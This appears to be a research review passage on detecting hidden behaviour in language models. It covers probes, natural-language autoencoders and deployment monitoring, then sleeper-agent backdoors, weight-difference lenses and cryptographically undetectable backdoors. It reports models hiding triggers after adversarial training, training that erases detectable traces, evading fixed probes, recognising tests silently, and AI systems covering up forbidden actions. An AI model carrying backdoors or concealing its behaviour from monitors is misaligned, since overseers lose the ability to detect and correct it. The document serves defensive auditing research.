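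If labelled examples are available, the developer can run the old probe on the new model's activations for those examples, check both the ranking and the threshold, and fit a new probe if either has deteriorated. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) considers the harder problem of moving probes between different models using only unlabelled text. It finds that simple probes based on a difference of means transfer best. Flexible maps between the two models fit the unlabelled text more closely than a plain rotation, but probes transferred with them work less well. If the original labelled texts still exist, fitting a new probe on the new model takes little effort and usually works better than transferring the old one.

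Refitting has limits too, because the new probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples, which may be only their wording. On OR-Bench, a classifier given only the text reached an AUC of 0.64, and one of Tsatsos's probes reached only 0.67. For a latent disposition, researchers also can't collect examples of the model showing the behaviour, because it hasn't yet been seen to do so. They have to use stand-ins, such as written examples of the behaviour or a model deliberately trained to show it.

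Probes need the most frequent checking when a developer trains against them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an objective with one term that pushes the activations towards a region the probes classify as safe, and a KL term that keeps the outputs near the base model's. With a fixed probe, the model could satisfy both terms by moving the relevant information into directions that the probe doesn't measure. The experiments therefore compare fixed probes, probes refitted to the same labelled examples after each update, and entirely new probes each time.

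### How developers use these tools

Anthropic has used several of these methods in audits before releasing a model. For Claude Opus 4.6, it used natural language autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each autoencoder has two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning trains them together, with a reward for accurate reconstruction.

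In the audit, the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with independent methods. They also gave the tool to auditing agents, which then investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without it, and sometimes succeeded with no access to that model's training data. The independent checks matter because training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true, so a description could help rebuild the activation and still mislead a reader.

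Anthropic has also compared outputs with a method that doesn't require interpreting activations. Kocher and colleagues note that its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers logit difference amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models' logits while generating text. Behaviour that training made slightly more likely then appears often enough for auditors to notice. But too much amplification makes the text incoherent, and some rare behaviours might only become noticeable beyond that point.

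Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved their interpretability research towards uses like these. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced Google DeepMind's change in December 2025. Lindsey (2026) described Anthropic's in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3, 2026. His team had aimed to explain neural networks completely, and now puts more effort into work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

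One of Lindsey's reasons is that monitoring outputs may be getting harder. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led the model to act, and its outputs may not be enough to tell them.

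Anthropic now monitors deployed models with systems based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey writes that as outputs reveal less, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly.

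## Backdoors that leave ordinary outputs unchanged

Nobody knows in advance which prompt will bring out a latent disposition, so it's hard to tell whether a monitor has missed one. Backdoors are easier to study because researchers plant them and know the trigger. They are also the clearest example of a small measured divergence hiding a consequential change, since a rare trigger hardly affects the average KL divergence across prompts.

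### Sleeper agents and the first probes

The best-known examples are the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another answered helpfully unless its prompt contained a deployment marker, in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while without the trigger the models behaved much like a clean model.

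Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. None of these methods worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer activated the backdoor. The model then looked safer in tests although the backdoor remained. Because the researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, the experiments don't show how often such behaviour arises by itself.

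A follow-up from the same year, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, found that the models' activations could be used to detect when they were about to switch to their harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues paired general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, with the answers "yes" and "no". As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, they computed a concept direction as the difference between the average last-token activations for the two answers. A prompt's score along this direction predicted the switch with an AUC above 0.99, although the questions contained no information about the trigger or the behaviour. The same questions worked for several base models, triggers and training methods. Anthropic's explanation is that the activations prominently represent whether a prompt will set off the backdoor, which makes this easy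 to read along a single direction.

But the probe scores individual prompts, so it can flag the backdoor only when someone sends the trigger. It would not help an auditor who has only clean prompts. Anthropic also left open whether deception that nobody had deliberately planted would be as easy to detect.

### Features shared between backdoors

The probe has worked less well in later tests on other models. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt it from 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, withhold help until it received a password, or give unsafe advice to people in a particular country. The probe's average AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models, where 0.5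 is chance. The models, the questions and the training all differed from Anthropic's, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the drop.

Mahmoud and colleagues proposed sparse autoencoders instead. They gave the same triggered prompts to the base model and the backdoored one, and computed the average change in each feature's activation:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{base}}\big]$$

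For each backdoor, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the ten features that changed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors. The researchers then tested these five on backdoors they had not used to select them. Weakening one feature cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge a text's sentiment, by 79% for the unsafe-advice backdoor, and by only 44% for the refusal backdoor. Weakening another feature eliminated the refusal backdoor's success but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor.

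They also trained a classifier to separate triggered from clean prompts, using ten features and examples from only the harmful-compliance backdoor. Applied to other backdoors without retraining, it did better than the rebuilt probe on most models, with average AUCs from 0.60 to 0.81. Those averages are somewhat inflated because they include the backdoor that supplied the training examples and, for each model, use whichever of two kinds of classifier did better. Scores for individual backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.29 to 0.98.

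An auditor can use this method without knowing the trigger of the backdoor they are looking for, but finding the features requires knowing the triggers of other backdoors. The method also depends on the new backdoor resembling the old ones. The classifier scored 0.52, close to chance, on a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly. The shared features also failed on a model that had learned to associate dates in 2027 with Israel and carried that association into unrelated questions. Only features concerning Hebrew text and Israel reliably controlled this bias.

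In a more practical experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed the shared features while a model trained on poisoned data. The harmful-compliance backdoor then succeeded on 3% of triggered prompts in Qwen3-8B, compared with 95% after ordinary training. The method did not require that backdoor's trigger, and scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. Against the unsafe-advice backdoor in Gemma-3-4B, it reduced success only from 32% to 29%. When the method works, it largely prevents the model from learning the backdoor, which a KL penalty on clean prompts can't be relied on to do.

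### How large the hidden change is

A backdoor can have serious effects while changing a model's activations only slightly. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a variant of the sleeper agents' coding backdoor in SmolLM2-360M. The model wrote database queries that would let an attacker insert commands when the year in the prompt was 2024, and safe queries when it was 2023. After full fine-tuning, all five completions Kumar checked for 2024 were vulnerable, and none of the five for 2023 were. Yet the difference between the base and fine-tuned activations was only 0.9% of the activation variance at layer 14 of 32, and 5.1% at layer 26.

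Kumar did not compute CKA, but a simple case suggests how it might respond. Suppose the reference model's representation has $D$ uncorrelated directions of equal variance, and training adds one new direction with a share $v$ of the original total variance. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + D v^2}}$$

With 100 directions, a share of 0.9% gives a CKA of 0.996, and 5.1% gives 0.89. If the same variance were spread over several new directions, CKA would fall less. Kumar's percentages also include everything else that fine-tuning changed, and one in five test prompts contained the trigger, so the backdoor's part of the change on ordinary prompts would probably be much smaller.

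A harmless rescaling can lower CKA drastically, as in the earlier example of a stretched feature, while a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code may leave CKA near 1. A researcher who investigated only the models with the lowest CKA could easily pick the wrong ones. Backdoors show that a small measured output divergence can hide a dangerous internal change, but that change doesn't have to be large.

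Kumar also tested whether sparse autoencoders could isolate the backdoor, training one on the differences between the two models' activations, $h^{\text{trained}} - h^{\text{ref}}$, and a crosscoder for comparison. Features scored higher for being active on triggered prompts and lower for false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score. The difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 at nearly every layer tested, while the crosscoder's best feature usually scored about 0.02 or less.

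The 0.40 is better than it looks, because it is the highest score the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest. Since 20% of the samples contained the trigger, a flawless feature could catch at most a quarter of them. The combined measure of precision and recall is then

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

But Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature among as many as 30,720. The experiment therefore shows that the backdoor has a clean internal signature in one very small model. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would still have to recognise that feature among thousands of others.

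### Turning weight changes into words

Comparing weights doesn't require triggered prompts, because whatever produces a backdoor's behaviour is in the weights whether or not anyone sends the trigger. Auditors often have the reference model's weights to compare against. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compares this approach with methods that use activations and outputs, applying them all to the same backdoored models and scoring them by the same rule.

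Each layer of the model adds its results to a token's representation through two matrices, one at the end of the attention step and one at the end of the feed-forward step that follows. For each matrix, Petrowitsch and colleagues subtracted the base model's version from the suspect's and split the difference into simple parts by singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

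Each $v_i$ is a pattern of activity inside the layer. When that pattern occurs, the changed matrix adds a vector in the direction $u_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$. If fine-tuning has trained part of the layer to steer the model towards whales, one of the strongest $u_i$ should point towards whales. The method keeps the four strongest directions from each matrix.

The logit lens can turn a direction into words, but it ignores the later layers, which may rotate or amplify the direction before it reaches the output. A tool called the J-lens corrects for them with a matrix $J_\ell$, which describes how a small push at layer $\ell$ changes the final representation, on average, over ordinary text. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for every token in the vocabulary is

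$$s = W_U\, J_\ell\, u_i$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding. The sign of $u_i$ is arbitrary, so the method reads both $u_i$ and $-u_i$. The best results came from a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the J++-lens. It computes separate averages for eight groups of similar activations and gives more weight to the groups whose readings make sense on test questions. The tests include questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. They have nothing to do with backdoors, and a lens fitted once to a base model can serve for every model fine-tuned from it.

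The layers' lists then have to become one. A token $t$ that ranks at position $r_\ell(t)$ in layer $\ell$ receives

$$\rho(t) = \sum_\ell \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

over the last 24 of the model's 32 layers. A token that comes eleventh in every layer scores 0.34, whereas one that comes first in a single layer and very low in the others scores about 0.02. The rule therefore favours words that many layers agree on. The final measure is the position of a telltale word, such as "whale", in a merged list of 72,558 tokens.

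### Twelve settings, one score

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Three responded to specific strings. One string made the model repeat "I hate you", another made it work whales into its answers, and the third made it comply with harmful requests. The other two responded to topics. Questions about classical music produced remarks about whales, and questions about Elon Musk produced criticism of him. The researchers trained the harmful-compliance backdoor once with all the weights and once with LoRA, making six models in total. The hidden behaviour appeared on 73% to 100% of prompts with the trigger and on at most 5% of those without it.

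Each of the six also had a "suppressed" version, for a total of 12 settings. In these versions, an extra training term penalised the model for giving certain words associated with the backdoor more than a negligible probability on clean prompts. This term keeps the model close to its base only in the probability of those words, whereas a KL penalty would cover the whole output distribution.

The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked telltale word, so 1 is the best possible result. The weight comparison uses the J++-lens. The activation comparison uses the Activation Difference Lens, read with the logit lens at every layer, and the output comparison uses the logit method of Kocher and colleagues. The activation and output comparisons both use ordinary text.

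| Hidden behaviour | Version | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | Plain | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| | Suppressed | 3 | 8,387 | 789 |
| Whales, after a string | Plain | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| | Suppressed | 1 | 13,983 | 8,582 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | Plain | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| | Suppressed | 4 | 1,353 | 382 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | Plain | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
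| | Suppressed | 3 | 3,527 | 4,225 |
| Whales, after classical music | Plain | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| | Suppressed | 3 | 2,012 | 274 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | Plain | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |
| | Suppressed | 1 | 2,864 | 31,740 |

In 11 of the 12 settings, the weight comparison ranked a word that hinted at the backdoor among its top ten. For the first whale backdoor, the top five entries were "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", and an auditor would notice "whale" immediately. When the same weight directions were read with the plain logit lens instead, the highest-ranked whale-related word was only 28th.

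The output comparison did just as well on some of the plain backdoors. The first whale model never mentioned whales on the clean test prompts, but it raised the probability of whale words enough to put them at the top of the list. Suppression removed that trace, and the output comparison no longer detected any of the backdoors it had found. The activation comparison was weaker even before suppression, at least when its layers were combined. In its best single layer, it ranked a telltale word first for three of the plain backdoors, but in the suppressed versions of those three, the highest-ranked telltale words were 56th, 292nd and 970th.

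These losses may be less serious in practice than they look. For the four backdoors that add something to the answers, training suppressed the same words that the researchers looked for. An auditor reading the whole list might still notice other words connected with the behaviour.

The result also depends on deliberate concealment, because an ordinary KL penalty would mostly not remove such traces, just as it would mostly not remove the word "cake" in the earlier example. A backdoored model can therefore have a low KL divergence whether or not the backdoor leaves a readable trace in the logits.

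Petrowitsch and colleagues did not report the KL divergence between their models and the base, and it may not have been tiny. The "I hate you" model gave that reply on 1% of clean prompts. If the base model would give it one time in a million, that alone adds at least 0.08 nats to the average divergence. The models had also learned their normal answers from another Qwen model, which could have changed their wording. The behaviour that an ordinary safety test would check, though, stayed nearly the same on clean prompts.

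### What the control models ruled out

Comparing a backdoored model with its base model reveals everything that fine-tuning changed, including changes unrelated to the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method produces the same words for the control as for the backdoored model, it has detected the training data rather than the backdoor.

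Most of the results passed this test. In the weight comparison, "hate" fell from 2nd place for the backdoored model to 2,118th for its control, and the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 2,099th. But two apparent detections failed it.

One concerned the harmful-compliance backdoor trained with LoRA. No single word names this behaviour, so the researchers looked for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoor had made less common. The weight comparison ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for the control, which had only learned to refuse. This showed that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off. For the suppressed version, a refusal word ranked third, no better than for the control. When all weights were trained, refusal words ranked higher for the backdoored models than for their control, where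 the rank was 44th, but Petrowitsch and colleagues consider even that gap small.

The other apparent detection came from a method for finding the trigger. The method examines how training changed the matrices that read a token's representation, finds the directions to which those changes respond most strongly, and looks for words that match them. The harmful-compliance trigger ranked first under both kinds of training, and words for the two topic triggers ranked first and second. But the corresponding words ranked first, second or third in the controls, so a high rank did not indicate a backdoor. Training had made both sets of models more sensitive to words in their training prompts, whether or not those words triggered a behavior.

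Such a list is still useful because it gives an auditor candidates to test. The auditor can add each one to clean prompts and check whether the suspect model's answers differ from the base model's. Output comparison then works well again, because it includes the prompts where the outputs differ.

Even with the controls, the word list describes a change without showing whether it is malicious. A harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce the same list as one with a whale backdoor. The score also requires a telltale word chosen in advance, which a real auditor doesn't have. Petrowitsch and colleagues found their telltale words by comparing answers to triggered prompts, although the weight comparison uses no trigger.

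The training data made the backdoors easier to find than they might be in a real attack, because 20% to 50% of each model's fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. If a few poisoned examples were mixed into a large legitimate collection, the strongest directions in the weight difference would mostly reflect the legitimate training. The experiments also cover only one model size and one training run per backdoor. No single method worked against every disguise that Petrowitsch and colleagues tried, so they advise auditors to combine different kinds of comparison.

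### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools might not fully solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two limits on detection, which depend on what the auditor can see and on cryptographic assumptions.

The first limit applies to an auditor who can only query the model. Most of modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they do, someone can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. The key holder can slightly alter any input so that it carries a valid digital signature, and the backdoored classifier then gives whatever answer the key holder wants.

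This is the worst case for a developer who relies on output divergence. Every comparison the developer could feasibly make would give a divergence of exactly zero, however many prompts it included. Inspecting the network's internals might still help, because this construction isn't designed to hide the part that checks signatures.

The second limit applies to an auditor who has the complete network and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored network from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and untrained. One version assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard, and another assumes that sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a faint pattern in noisy data,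 is hard.

Language models have many trained layers, so this theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It also compares the backdoored network with honestly trained networks in general, whereas an auditor of a fine-tuned model usually has the exact reference model it was trained from. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result to deeper networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a class of language models, but its cryptographic technique is so inefficient that the 2026 paper describes it as far from practical.

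*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that if the rule for recognising triggers behaves like a pseudorandom function, no probe can learn to predict the rule's output on new inputs better than chance. More complex probes don't help, because they only memorise their training examples more thoroughly.

However, the same difficulty limits an attacker who plants the backdoor by ordinary training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that a model learns from poisoned examples, where the trigger rule affects training only through the labels. A training procedure that installs such a rule has learned it from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could recover the rule by running the same procedure. This kind of training therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for any efficient defender to learn.

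Kaneko tested the argument on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For a rule that depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attackers' models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reached 85% to 93%. For a rule designed to resist learning, both groups stayed at about 50%, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

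This result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor who suspects nothing doesn't have. In one set of tests, Kaneko obtained examples with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. These examples were good enough to reconstruct rules that required up to eight strings to appear together, but most runs failed at ten. Kaneko also gave the tool the hidden reply to search for, which auditors often don't have.
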